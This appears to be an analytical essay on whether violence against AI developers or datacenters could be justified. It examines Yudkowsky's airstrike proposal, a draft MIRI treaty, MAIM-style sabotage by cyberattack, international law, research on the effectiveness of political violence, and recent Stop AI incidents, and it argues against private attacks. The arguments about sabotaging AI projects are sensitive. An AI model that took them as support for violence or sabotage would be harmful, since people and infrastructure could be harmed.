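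Bostrom argued that the need to prevent humanity's destruction would override national sovereignty in such a case. He thought a country that pressed ahead without adequate regulation would be committing an act of aggression, because it would endanger the rest of the world more than by firing several nuclear missiles in random directions. He limited the intervention to the force needed to reduce the threat to an acceptable level, and suggested compensating the people of the country attacked, many of whom would bear little or no responsibility for their leaders' decisions.

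Bostrom's proposal reserves force for states but does not require them to act under law. It would allow a powerful country to act alone if it couldn't get the others to agree. He did not propose such action against AI developers, and the same paper recommends developing superintelligence early because it could help people deal with other dangers.

### The *TIME* article

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Later that month, Yudkowsky (2023) argued in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* that the halt had to be indefinite and worldwide, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Under his proposal, governments would shut down the large clusters of chips used to train AI, track every such chip sold, and cap the computing power that anyone could use for training. They would also make immediate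 international agreements to stop the work from moving elsewhere.

He argued that if intelligence showed that "a country outside the agreement" was building a cluster, governments should fear a war less than a breach of the moratorium and be willing to destroy the datacenter by airstrike. He wanted diplomats to say explicitly that preventing extinction by AI took priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange. He also wrote that allied nuclear powers should be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" if that would reduce the risk of large training runs.

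The article did not propose starting a nuclear war, bombing the datacenters that companies were running at the time, or any action by private individuals. Yudkowsky complains that opponents quoted him as calling for "nuking datacenters", a phrase he never used. Vice's headline, *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, is closer to what he wrote. He ranked extinction as worse than nuclear war, but the headline omits his belief that developing advanced AI would lead to extinction.

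Critics had some reason to associate Yudkowsky with nuclear strikes. On a podcast shortly before the article, he imagined the United States and China signing a treaty to use nuclear weapons against Russia if it built too large a cluster. He later withdrew this off-the-cuff remark. In 2026 he wrote that a conventional missile would be enough, and that he was proud of the taboo against using nuclear weapons first.

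Other objections were fair. When readers discussed *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one defended it as a call for a treaty "with teeth", and another replied that it went considerably further because it proposed attacking countries that had never signed. Yudkowsky later described the strike as protecting a ban that was already working, but his wording in *TIME* clearly covers a country that had never agreed to the ban.

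The risk of nuclear war is also a serious drawback. If a strike had a 1% chance of starting a nuclear war that killed 2 billion people, it would kill 20 million people on average. To save more people than it killed, it would have to cut the risk of extinction by more than a quarter of a percentage point. Someone who thinks that the datacenter would almost certainly kill everyone might expect a strike to do that easily. One LessWrong reader who put the overall risk from AI at about 1% wrote that the proposals would be deranged at that level of risk. The reader also feared that a long ban would cause hundreds of millions of deaths by delaying life-extending medicine.

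### Why Yudkowsky thinks lawful force is different

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky explains that people can predict and avoid lawful force partly because it comes from only a few sources, such as a country, a state and a city, whose rules almost anyone can learn. This holds even for unjust rules. A peasant who must hand over two thirds of the harvest lives under a terrible law but knows how to avoid punishment.

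He also argues that only law can apply everywhere. If a product endangers only customers who understand the danger, he would generally leave the decision to them and the company. If it hurts bystanders, as cigarette smoke does, different places can try different rules. But a superhuman AI built in Iceland could kill people on the other side of the world, so the rule has to cover Iceland too. Private attackers cannot impose such a rule. Governments greatly slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, which some people in the 1940s and 1950s had thought would take a world dictatorship.

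Yudkowsky's hardest case is North Korea, which he says has about 50 nuclear bombs. If North Korea stole chips and built an unmonitored datacenter, he would have diplomats warn that the datacenter would be destroyed with conventional weapons unless it was shut down. If diplomacy failed, he would want the threat carried out despite the risk of nuclear retaliation, which he thinks is unlikely.

He defends his bluntness by arguing that wars often start when leaders fail to predict how others will respond. He suggests that Hitler invaded Poland partly because he mistook polite British warnings for weakness. A commenter disputed this, saying that Hitler's foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, had convinced himself that Britain was bluffing and had the German embassy in London send Hitler translations from newspapers that favoured appeasement. If that is right, plain language may not be enough,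 because a leader can hear a clear threat and still not believe it.

A warning also protects only the people who can act on it. North Korea's government could avoid an airstrike by closing the datacenter, but a technician it had ordered to work there, or a family living nearby, might have no such choice. For them, the strike would be little more avoidable than a private attack. The strike might still be justified, but its defenders would have to defend killing them as a lesser evil.

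### A draft treaty and a plan for deterrence

MIRI has written a treaty of the kind Yudkowsky wants. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Its main limits concern how many arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model:

| Activity | Rule |
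|---|---|
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Holding more than 16 H100 chips or their equivalent (about $500,000 worth in 2025) | Allowed only in monitored facilities |

The treaty would forbid anyone to train another AI model on the scale of China's DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. It would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer. To check compliance, governments would inspect suspected sites, interview researchers and protect whistleblowers.

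Enforcement would begin with export controls, diplomacy and economic sanctions, aimed mainly at countries outside the treaty. If those failed, members could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the political will for this. They also accept that central control of AI chips and the tracking of researchers could help authoritarian governments, though they think uncontrolled development of superintelligence would help such governments more.

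The limits on chips and training fit Yudkowsky's description of lawful force well, because a company can count its chips and calculate how much computing a training run will need. Researchers would find it harder to predict which ideas the ban on research covered.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence that does not depend on a treaty. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project by cyberattack or even by striking its datacenters. Fear of sabotage would discourage every state from trying.

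This sabotage would not be lawful force merely because governments carried it out. A secret cyberattack follows no published rule, and its targets may not know how they could have avoided it. Rival governments could make the threat more predictable by announcing which projects they would attack, but each would still be judging a dispute in which it had a stake.

### Rebels and states that break their own rules

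One commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* agreed that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism but denied that only states can provide it. The commenter argued that the English Parliament's use of force against Charles I in the 1640s was legitimate because Parliament was upholding rules that the king was breaking, not because it was part of the state. The commenter added that people with no other recourse can be expected to act in self-defence.

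Another commenter pointed to the American Revolution. Someone replied by suggesting that the colonists had first declared a new government and then defended it, but a further commenter showed that the fighting came first. The battles of Lexington and Concord took place in April 1775, and the colonists invaded Quebec that year, while the Declaration of Independence came in July 1776. Declaring independence also cannot be enough to make force legitimate, since any individual could declare himself sovereign. A more convincing reply was that the colonists' leaders claimed to be defending specific rights that English law already recognised.

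Both examples show that legitimate force does not always come from the existing government. But they give little support to a person acting alone who attacks an AI company, because Parliament and the Continental Congress were assemblies that followed known procedures and claimed to represent many people. Several commenters also thought it mattered whether people had peaceful ways to change the law, and the American colonists had no such way through the British Parliament.

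A commenter living in Russia at first found the distinction between lawful and unlawful violence unintuitive. The commenter attributed this to Russian laws on fraud and extremism, which they said are so broad that everyone breaks them, letting officials punish whomever they like. Even when such laws are published, people cannot avoid force by obeying them. Yudkowsky's argument is about well-run states, but a worldwide treaty would also rely on badly run states to enforce it at home. Those states could use its restrictions on research to punish scientists they disliked.

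Someone else asked what people should do if the law refuses to act, and whether any principle makes violence outside the state always wrong. One person answered that on Yudkowsky's view the result would be extinction, and that private violence still could not prevent it. Neither this argument about results nor the greater predictability of lawful force shows that private violence could never be justified.

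Legal restrictions may well come too late. Another commenter argued that governments usually restrict a weapon only after a frightening demonstration of its power. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 followed the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the gas attack on Halabja in 1988 helped bring about the Chemical Weapons Convention. Bostrom had warned in 2002 against waiting for such a demonstration, because it might itself cause human extinction.

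### Strikes on a country that never signed

Predictable force can still be illegal. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states from using or threatening force against one another. The Charter allows force if the Security Council authorises it, or in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs".

An AI treaty could not override these rules. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty does not bind a country that has not accepted it, and the Charter prevails over any agreement that conflicts with it. The convention also voids a treaty that a state is forced to sign by unlawful threats. Today that rule would void a treaty imposed through Russell's ultimatum or through Bostrom's proposal to make reluctant countries join.

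Self-defence is a weak justification for striking a datacenter, since building one is not an armed attack. Many lawyers accept that a state may strike first if an attack is imminent, but they usually require the need for self-defence to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". A training run that might produce a dangerous system months later would hardly meet that standard. In 1981, Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor that it said Iraq would use to make weapons, and the Security Council condemned the strike unanimously. The International Court of Justice has since advised that if using force would be illegal, so is threatening it. The warning that Yudkowsky would send to North Korea therefore raises the same legal problem as striking the datacenter.

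The clearest legal route is through the UN Security Council, which could declare that a project to build superhuman AI threatens international peace and then authorise force, even against a country that had signed no treaty restricting such projects. Each of the Council's five permanent members can veto a resolution, so Russia, France or Britain could still block one that the United States and China supported. The Council could also never authorise a strike on a permanent member against that member's will.

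Some scholars take a more permissive view of preventive force. In *Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the Morality of War*, Dipert (2006) doubts that preventive war is clearly illegal in every case and argues that its morality depends on how well justified the attacker's beliefs are. *Justifying Preventive Force* (2005) defends such force if states decide on it through a suitable institutional process. On either view, governments would need to show other countries strong evidence that a datacenter was dangerous, which would be difficult while experts disagree about the risk. Without the Council's approval, a strike on a country outside the treaty would very probably be illegal, even if it met Yudkowsky's description of lawful force.

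### Whether supporting such a treaty is advocating violence

There is a straightforward case that Yudkowsky's proposal advocates violence. An airstrike destroys property and can kill people, whoever orders it. Yudkowsky writes that it would be beneath his dignity to pretend that his proposal does not invoke force. If Lackey is right that a conditional call for war is still a call for war, it makes no difference that the strike depends on a country's defiance.

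The case against starts from the ordinary meaning of "advocating violence". Police will ultimately use force against someone who refuses to pay taxes or resists arrest, but nobody says that supporters of income tax advocate violence. Yudkowsky argues that most people correctly feel less endangered by someone who calls for a law than by someone who calls for street violence. He also hopes that a clear threat would make the strike unnecessary. On Perkins's view of Russell, that hope counts in his favour if he has good reason for it.

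Supporting inspections, and sanctions on countries that cheat, is no more advocacy of violence than supporting any other law. But someone who wants governments to bomb a datacenter in a country that never signed the agreement is advocating an act of war under certain conditions, as Russell did. Yudkowsky did this in his *TIME* article, so he has to defend it as a proposal about war. He did not advocate private violence, because he asked only governments to use force. Nor was the article incitement, since the strike he described would enforce an agreement that did not yet exist.

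## What research shows about whether political violence works

The consequentialist dispute over attacking an AI company depends mostly on how likely an attack would be to lower the risk of extinction. Nobody can measure that probability directly, but political scientists have studied whether violence has helped people achieve other aims, and opponents of violence rely on their results. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky writes that nonviolent civil movements achieve their goals more often than violent ones, especially in states with functioning police.

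The expected-value argument for violence could hold even if violence had only a small chance of success, so evidence that violence sets back its own cause matters more here than evidence that it rarely succeeds.

### Campaigns against governments

The political scientist Erica Chenoweth originally considered trying to prove that violent resistance works better than peaceful resistance. Chenoweth and Maria Stephan then spent two years collecting data on 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to overthrow a government or liberate a territory (Harvard Gazette, 2019). Wasow (2020) cites their early results in *Agenda Seeding*: about 53% of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with about 26% of violent ones. In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Chenoweth and Stephan (2011) argue that peaceful campaigns attract far more supporters, which helps to separate a regime from the people it depends on. Levine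 adds in notes on the book that the difference remained when they held other factors constant, and that countries where peaceful campaigns won were much more likely to become stable democracies.

Chenoweth and Stephan classified each campaign by its main method, so a mostly unarmed movement counted as nonviolent even if some of its members rioted. The sociologists Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley objected in 2018 that this leaves out a good deal of street fighting. They found that riots were associated with political liberalisation in undemocratic countries. If they are right, some of the successes that Chenoweth and Stephan credit to nonviolence may be partly due to rioting.

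Peaceful campaigns have also become less successful. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34% of nonviolent revolutions since 2010 had succeeded, compared with 65% in the 1990s. About 8% of violent revolutions since 2010 had succeeded.

### Terrorist groups

Abrahms (2006) examined the 28 groups that the US State Department had listed as foreign terrorist organisations since 2001. He compared their 42 stated policy objectives with the outcomes and found that they had achieved three, or 7%. Counting limited successes raises the figure to 17%. The leading study of economic sanctions, which many experts consider a weak tool, found that sanctions work 34% of the time. Abrahms scored the groups generously, crediting terrorism with every success even where a peace process might have been responsible, and not penalising groups for provoking reprisals.

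All three successes went to groups that mostly attacked military and diplomatic targets. Hezbollah drove foreign forces out of southern Lebanon in 1984 and 2000, and the Tamil Tigers won control of parts of Sri Lanka from 1990, though the Sri Lankan army destroyed the group in 2009. Groups that mostly attacked civilian targets, which Abrahms defines to include businesses, achieved none of their objectives.

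Abrahms explains this with the theory from social psychology that people infer someone's goals from the effects of their actions. If a boy sees his mother close a door and the room becomes quieter, he concludes that she wanted quiet. Likewise, people who see terrorists killing civilians and spreading fear conclude that the terrorists want to destroy their society, whatever the terrorists' actual demands. They then see no point in making concessions. An attacker who wanted only a limit on AI training could easily meet the same response.

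Other scholars think terrorism often works. Robert Pape found that target countries made significant policy changes after six of eleven suicide-terrorism campaigns between 1980 and 2003. Abrahms replies that ten of the eleven were against Israel, Sri Lanka or Turkey, and that Pape counted minor concessions as victories, such as Israel's release of the Hamas leader Ahmed Yassin from prison in 1997. However, the economists Eric Gould and Esteban Klor found in 2010 that terrorist attacks made Israelis more willing to give up territory, although very high levels of violence had the opposite effect.

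Abrahms also accepts that terrorism attracts attention. A wave of Palestinian attacks after 1967 helped put the Palestinian cause on the international agenda, and about two years after the murder of Israeli athletes at the Munich Olympics, the United Nations invited Yasser Arafat to address it. Attention is less useful to people who fear AI, since even Anthropic already warns its shareholders about extinction.

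The State Department's list may leave out some successful groups, because a group that wins has little reason to remain a terrorist organisation. Slate (2015) mentions the French withdrawal from Algeria as a possible success. It also notes that the African National Congress, which bombed civilian targets in the 1980s, achieved nearly all its goals when apartheid ended, and that the Irish Republican Army won concessions in the Good Friday Agreement of 1998. None of these cases shows that attacks on civilians caused the outcome. The African National Congress also had mass support at home and allies abroad.

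The political scientist Virginia Page Fortna tried to make a fairer comparison by studying civil war rebels who used terrorism alongside those who did not. According to Slate, rebels who avoided terrorism won about 20% of the time, and those who used it did worse. Rebels who used terrorism were also much less likely to reach a negotiated settlement, and when they did, they often got less from it.

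### Riots and elections

Studies of individual outbreaks of violence can show whether violence turns the public against a cause. Wasow studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. He compared presidential voting in counties that had a protest within 100 miles in the previous two years with voting in similar counties farther away. He treated the Democratic vote as a measure of support for the coalition that backed civil rights.

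Counties near protests might have differed in other ways, so Wasow also used the weather. In April 1968, riots followed the assassination of Martin Luther King Jr., but rain kept people indoors in some places. Rainfall is unlikely to have depended on local politics, so Wasow could use it to estimate how the riots affected the vote that November. As a check, he looked at rain before the assassination and later in April, when there were few protests, and found no relationship with the vote.

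| Comparison | Change in Democratic vote share |
|---|---|
| Near nonviolent protests, elections of 1964 to 1972 | Up 1.6 percentage points |
| Near violent protests, elections of 1964 to 1972 | Down 2.2 to 5.4 points |
| Near the riots of April 1968, compared directly | Down 1.6 to 1.8 points |
| Near the riots of April 1968, estimated from rainfall | Down 5.6 to 7.9 points |

The Democratic candidate, Hubert Humphrey, narrowly lost the 1968 election to Richard Nixon. Wasow simulated the election 10,000 times without the April riots, adding about two percentage points to Humphrey's vote in the affected counties. Humphrey won about 75% of the simulations. The simulation assumes the size of the effect, so it is not separate evidence that the riots hurt him.

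The news coverage fits this account. When police or mobs attacked peaceful marchers, newspapers wrote about civil rights, and the share of Americans who called civil rights the country's most important problem rose from about 5% in December 1962 to 48% in mid-1963. When protesters started the violence, newspapers wrote about riots. By August 1967, about 41% of Americans called crime and disorder the most important problem.

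Voters in Los Angeles responded differently to the 1992 riot, which began after a jury acquitted four police officers whom a bystander had filmed beating Rodney King, a Black motorist. Fifty-four people died in the riot. Californians voted on funding for public schools and universities in June 1990 and again in June 1992, about a month after the riot. Public schools mattered more than universities to the rioters' communities, and in the part of Los Angeles around the riot, support for school funding rose by 4.9 percentage points relative to support for university funding. The rise was about 7.3 points among Black voters and 2.8 among white voters. It was greatest near the centre of the riot, and there was almost no change in San Diego or San Francisco.

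These results are compatible with Wasow's. After a riot, local voters may decide that their schools need more money, while voters far away turn to a candidate who promises order. Much of the change in Los Angeles came from people who registered and voted because of the riot, many of whom shared the rioters' grievances. A lone attacker with no large community behind him can't expect a similar response.

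Earlier research on the 1960s was also mixed. Wasow cites Fording, who found that violence by Black Americans led to higher welfare spending under certain conditions. Other scholars found that unrest led to more spending on police. In writing about Wasow's research, Blei quotes a political scientist who warns against applying it directly to the present, because racial politics have changed and the riots of the 1960s were far more destructive than recent ones.

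### Radical flanks

Even if violence discredits the people who commit it, it might help moderates in the same movement by making them look reasonable. This is called a positive radical flank effect. If the public blames the whole movement instead, the effect is negative.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 participants. In the first, people read about an animal-rights group that used either moderate or radical tactics. They then all read the same description of a second group, which held peaceful demonstrations. Support for the second group averaged 5.25 among people who had read about radical tactics and 5.01 among the others. The second experiment, on the climate movement, found an effect of about the same size. Making the first group's goals more radical did little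 to increase support for the second group, so the benefit seems to come from the contrast in tactics.

In the animal-rights experiment, radical tactics lowered support for the group that used them from 3.94 to 2.99, about four times as much as they raised support for the moderates. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes six other experiments, also by Willer and Feinberg with a colleague, in which extreme protests made people identify less with movements including animal rights and opposition to abortion.

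"Radical" in these experiments does not always mean "violent". The radical animal-rights group was described as blocking traffic, pouring blood and entrails over meat trucks, and in some cases advocating violence against farmers, but nobody in the description was killed or injured. The experiment cannot show which of these tactics produced the effect. Prospect points out that the public sees Just Stop Oil as the environmental movement's radical flank, but that throwing soup at paintings is nothing like targeting executives.

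*The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) came closer to isolating the effect of violence. In its British experiment, 485 people read about students who wanted a university to serve more sustainable food. The radical students harassed people verbally and physically, and injured a security guard. Reading about them alongside a peaceful group increased support for the peaceful group. In a second experiment, 455 Americans read about a movement against fracking. The moderates did not clearly benefit, but the radicals lost support. People who already sympathised with the cause reacted more strongly.

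Studies of real events are less encouraging for moderates. Dasch and colleagues report that an unexpected riot in Barcelona reduced support for anti-austerity protesters. But in 2020, conservatives who lived near a mix of peaceful and violent Black Lives Matter protests seemed to support the protesters' main policy goals more. Chenoweth and Kurt Schock compared whole campaigns and found no significant effect of radical flanks, positive or negative.

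Experiments may make the positive effect look stronger than it is. As Simpson and colleagues acknowledge, people who read about two groups in quick succession are especially likely to contrast them. The descriptions also present the groups as clearly separate, whereas a movement's opponents have good reason to blur the difference.

### Sabotage

Farrer and Klein (2019), in *How radical environmental sabotage impacts US elections*, found that the Green Party did worse in elections where environmentalists had destroyed property nearby. They suggest that voters may be more forgiving if conventional politics has visibly failed. People who fear AI could try to use that as an excuse for sabotage, but it would be hard to convince voters that politics had already failed when governments have only begun to consider a treaty.

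Sabotage can cost a company money without stopping its project. In 2017, two activists confessed to damaging the Dakota Access oil pipeline in the United States. They had caused millions of dollars in damage, but the pipeline began carrying oil that year.

Threats against a company's business partners have sometimes achieved more. Animal-rights activists in Britain harassed people linked to Huntingdon Life Sciences, a company that tested products on animals, and its bank dropped it. The government then arranged for the Bank of England to provide the company with banking services, and courts later jailed leaders of the campaign. Governments that see AI as essential to their security would have even more reason to rescue an AI company from such pressure.

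### Objections from LessWrong

Several commenters on Yudkowsky's essay doubted that the research is reliable. One had reviewed the literature on protests and was 80% confident that violent ones don't work, but only 40% confident that they backfire. Another replied that nobody wants to write a paper showing that violent protest works, and no reviewer wants to approve one.

Publication bias is a real problem in social science, but it has not shut out the argument that political violence works. Pape published his argument that suicide terrorism works in a leading political science journal, and Abrahms was writing against what he called the prevailing view that terrorism is effective. Chenoweth first hoped to show that violence worked. Journals may still prefer large effects, so there is reason for caution about the exact figures.

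The same commenter argued that successful violent movements conceal or justify their violence when they write the history, while governments have an interest in telling people that violence never works. As an example of violence going unpunished, the commenter mentioned former members of the Weathermen, an American group that carried out bombings in the 1970s, who later got prestigious university jobs. Someone else replied that their careers do not show that the group achieved its aims. The commenter's other examples, the American and Russian revolutions, are better evidence that violence can win, but both are still remembered as violent, which weakens the claim that successful movements conceal their violence.

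Misclassified campaigns could fully explain the gap in success rates that Chenoweth and Stephan found only if there were many of them. Suppose there were 100 campaigns of each kind, with 53 nonviolent successes and 26 violent ones. The success rates would be equal only if about 22 of the 53 nonviolent successes had really been violent. Historians are unlikely to have overlooked that many armed uprisings, but they could more easily have overlooked riots on the edges of peaceful movements, the problem Kadivar and Ketchley identified.

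The commenter also objected that surveys miss the effects of fear, since a successful violent group can scare people out of criticising it. This is a fair criticism of experiments in which people read about fictional activists. It applies less to Wasow's research, which used secret ballots, and hardly at all to Abrahms's, which measured whether groups got what they wanted.

A more serious difficulty is that failure can lead to violence. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) asks whether climate activists might turn to sabotage because their other efforts have failed. If desperate groups are the most likely to use violence, violent groups will often lose, but they might have lost without violence too. Abrahms answers that anyone who blames terrorists' failures on their weakness has conceded that they rarely change policy. That is a good reason to expect terrorism to fail, but it doesn't show that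 terrorism made the groups' prospects worse. Wasow's use of rainfall deals with the problem better, because where rain fell didn't depend on how desperate the protesters were.

### From regimes to a technology race

Most of this research is about people who wanted something that one government could grant, such as a change of regime or the withdrawal of an army. Stopping AI would require several governments to reach an agreement and keep it for years. If violence had a 7% chance of getting any one government to comply, and the chances were independent, it would get both the United States and China to comply about 0.5% of the time. Governments influence one another, so the true figure could be higher. But the groups Abrahms studied were large organisations that had been active since 1978 on average, and people who expect superhuman AI within a few years would have far less time.

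None of the campaigns in Chenoweth and Stephan's data resembles an attack by one person. The violent ones were mostly armed rebellions, so even their 26% success rate is a poor guide to whether a lone firebombing would work. One LessWrong commenter thought the attack on Altman's home was much more like a violent protest than an uprising. If so, the evidence about riots and radical flanks is more relevant, and most of it suggests that the public turns against those responsible.

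Few of these studies measure delay, which leaves room for doubt about any particular attack meant only to delay AI. But the delay would have to be long enough to outweigh the loss of public support, and people who want to restrict AI have a lot of support to lose. Yudkowsky says surveys seem to show that most people already think building superintelligence is a terrible idea. A movement in that position needs governments to act on what the public already believes, and does not need to shock people into listening.

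Consequentialists therefore have good reason, based on this research, to put the chance that an attack would help well below one half. The research is a much weaker basis for estimating how much harm an attack would do, because there is no way to convert a swing of a few percentage points in an election into a change in the risk of extinction. The success of peaceful revolutions also does not show that a peaceful campaign for an AI treaty would win. Crowds can bring down a government when soldiers refuse to fire on them, but they have no comparable way to stop a laboratory in another country.

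## Whether belief in extinction risk leads people to violence

Frightened people sometimes do things that cannot help them, so someone may attempt an attack despite evidence that attacks tend to backfire. Critics of the AI-risk communities think fear of extinction pushes people towards violence, and some say events in San Francisco in 2025 and 2026 have proved it.

### The critics' case

An essay published in April 2026 was titled "The Rational Conclusion of Doomerism Is Violence". "Doomerism" is an unfriendly name for the belief that AI will probably kill everyone. Critics who make this charge start from the premise, which nearly everybody accepts, that people may use force to stop a mass murderer. They ask why someone who sincerely believes that a few companies are about to kill eight billion people would settle for writing to a politician.

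The philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, thinks the danger comes from combining a utopian goal with utilitarian reasoning. If a good enough end can justify harmful means, and the end is a future with astronomical numbers of happy lives, then almost any present harm looks small by comparison.

After the attack on Altman's home, some technologists blamed the people who warn about extinction. A few online commentators called the suspect a "PauseAI activist", a label PauseAI disputes in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026). Weiss-Blatt told Goldman that the warning signs had been there all along, and asked how long "the people fueling AI panic" expected to avoid responsibility. Altman responded more mildly, writing within hours of the attack that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" but asking people to tone down their rhetoric and tactics (Rodriguez,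 Lozano and Oyekanmi, *If I am going to advocate for others to kill*, 2026).

The critics are making three different claims:

- Belief in extinction risk logically implies that violence is justified.
- The belief causes some people to commit violence, whether or not it justifies them.
- Believers who stay peaceful do not really believe what they say.

Someone can accept any one of these and reject the other two. For instance, the belief might cause violence even if it doesn't imply that violence is justified, because people can find a false inference tempting.

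### Whether the belief implies violence

For a forecast that AI will probably kill everyone to lead someone to attack, that person must also think that the attack would lower the risk, that nothing milder would do as well, and that morality permits it. If they don't think an attack would lower the risk, even certainty about extinction gives them no reason for violence.

Critics can answer that frightened people will easily add the missing beliefs themselves. The Soufan Center (2026), which studies security threats, highlighted a *CTC Sentinel* article by the terrorism scholar Yannick Veilleux-Lepage. He argues that a person could move from published AI-safety research to violence without distorting the research. They would only have to add the beliefs that institutions have failed and that individuals must now act.

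Campaigners who say that companies have captured the regulators, or that almost no time is left, come close to saying that politics has failed. But even if it has, that doesn't show that violence would work. A person who thinks that nothing can stop AI may have grounds for despair, but that belief gives them no reason to attack anyone, because they would expect an attack to fail too.

Torres's argument applies to fewer people than it may seem to. Many people fear the deaths of everyone now alive without hoping for a civilisation spread across galaxies, and longtermists such as MacAskill and Ord put strict limits on harmful means. But giving up the utopian hopes would not remove the danger, because a utilitarian who trusted their own estimates could justify a killing by a tiny reduction in the risk to the eight billion people alive today. Such a person is dangerous mostly because they are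 confident about what violence would achieve.

Some critics take a further step and conclude that the belief must be false. Their reasoning has this form:

1. If AI will probably kill everyone, then violence against AI companies is justified.
2. Violence against AI companies is not justified.
3. So AI will probably not kill everyone.

The argument is valid, but its first premise is true only if violence would help and morality would permit it. Someone who rejects violence can give up either of those assumptions and keep the forecast. They have good reason to do so, because the ethics of firebombing has no bearing on whether engineers can control a system far more intelligent than they are. (Opponents of abortion are in a different position, since the status of a foetus is itself a moral question.) It is a fallacy to judge a factual belief false because of its consequences, though bad consequences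 are a reason to check the evidence carefully before spreading the belief.

### Whether peaceful believers are insincere

Critics who accuse people of being insincere about extinction risk are judging belief by behaviour. Someone who says that a fire has started but stays seated probably doesn't believe it, and these critics conclude the same about people who predict extinction but respond with something as mild as a petition.

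Nonviolence is evidence against a person's stated belief in extinction risk only if someone who sincerely held that belief would choose violence. Someone who expects an attack to raise the risk will refuse to take part whether they put it at 1% or 99%, and so will someone who thinks killing is wrong whatever the stakes.

Peaceful acts that bring hardship or legal risk are better evidence of sincerity, and those of Guido Reichstadter, the Stop AI co-founder, are hard to explain as a pose. He staged a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. In December 2025, San Francisco police booked him into jail for allegedly breaking a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises. He was also awaiting trial with two other activists on trespass charges over blockades there, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Protest Leader Jailed as Stop AI Trial Delayed in San Francisco*.

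Goldman reports that Reichstadter had used similar methods in 2022, when he climbed a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. His civil disobedience began before his campaign against AI, which suggests that people carry over tactics from earlier causes as well as adopting them because of a new belief.

There is something unfair about claiming both that believers' peacefulness shows they are insincere and that their belief causes violence. A critic who claims both treats an attack as proof that the belief is dangerous and the absence of an attack as proof that believers are lying, so nothing believers do could count in their favour. A critic could consistently hold that most believers are insincere and that the few sincere ones are dangerous, but would need some evidence of insincerity other than peacefulness. It is also reckless to make this charge to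 anxious people, because it implies that only violence would show that they mean what they say.

### Stochastic terrorism

"Stochastic" means governed by chance. People who accuse a speaker of stochastic terrorism mean that heated speech to a large audience makes it predictable that somebody will commit violence, although nobody can predict who or when. The speaker does not have to call for violence, so the charge covers much speech that US law does not punish as incitement.

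Each listener has a small, independent chance of attacking someone in a given year because of the message, so the arithmetic is the same as for the unilateralist's curse.

| Each listener's chance of attacking | Chance of an attack with 1 million listeners | Chance of an attack with 10 million listeners |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 1% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 million | 10% | 63% |
| 1 in 1 million | 63% | Over 99.9% |

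So a message can make an attack likely even if almost every listener stays peaceful. The calculation is correct, but it applies to any frightening message that reaches enough people, including warnings about climate change or an unsafe medicine. It also applies to the AI industry's own statements. Anthropic has told investors that its technology might threaten humanity's existence, and Altman has called fear of AI justified. If predictability alone made a speaker responsible for violence, anyone who warned ten million people about a serious danger would be responsible for any violence that followed.

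The calculation also assumes that the warnings caused the attack. A person in a mental-health crisis who becomes obsessed with AI might otherwise have become obsessed with a politician or a neighbour. In that case, the warnings would have changed who was attacked without adding to the violence. Nobody can observe what the same person would have done without the warnings, so people can argue about a single case indefinitely.

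Responsibility therefore has to depend on whether the speaker has good grounds for the warning and could have given it in a less dangerous way, as well as on the size of the audience. Calling a particular executive a mass murderer gives an angry listener someone to blame, and a speaker can warn that a technology might kill everyone without doing so.

Tech Policy Press' *Less apocalyptic rhetoric can help mitigate anti tech violence* accepts that the leaders of AI companies must be open about the risks, but argues that they should avoid "doomerism", as Amodei also urged in early 2026. It compares apocalyptic talk about AI with the beliefs of white supremacist "accelerationists", who attack people and infrastructure to hasten the collapse of society. The comparison is poor because, unlike accelerationists, people who fear AI want to prevent the catastrophe they predict.

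The advice about tone is sensible but limited, because Amodei's own estimate of the risk is alarming however it is worded. Someone who thinks it is accurate can avoid insults and false certainty, but leaving out the alarming part would mislead people.

Weiss-Blatt criticizes even speakers who never mention violence. She pointed Goldman to a 2024 documentary in which Holly Elmore of PauseAI US urges activists to grasp how little time humanity may have. Weiss-Blatt accepted that Elmore is "never advocating violence" but objected to her "raising the stakes about doom".

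PauseAI predicts the opposite. In its view, people who fear for their future will look for something to do, and a peaceful movement gives them petitions, protests and other people who urge restraint. Without such movements, it expects more "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone". Both predictions could be right, since a campaign might frighten some people into violence and lead others away from it. No one has measured which happens more often.

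### The threat scare of November 2025

Sam Kirchner, who founded Stop AI with Reichstadter, is the clearest example of a movement member whose colleagues came to fear him. According to Stop AI's account, as summarised by City Journal, he assaulted another member who had refused to let him buy a weapon with the group's money. The group said his statements had made members afraid that he would use the weapon against employees of companies trying to build superintelligence. Goldman writes that Kirchner had reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence during the dispute.

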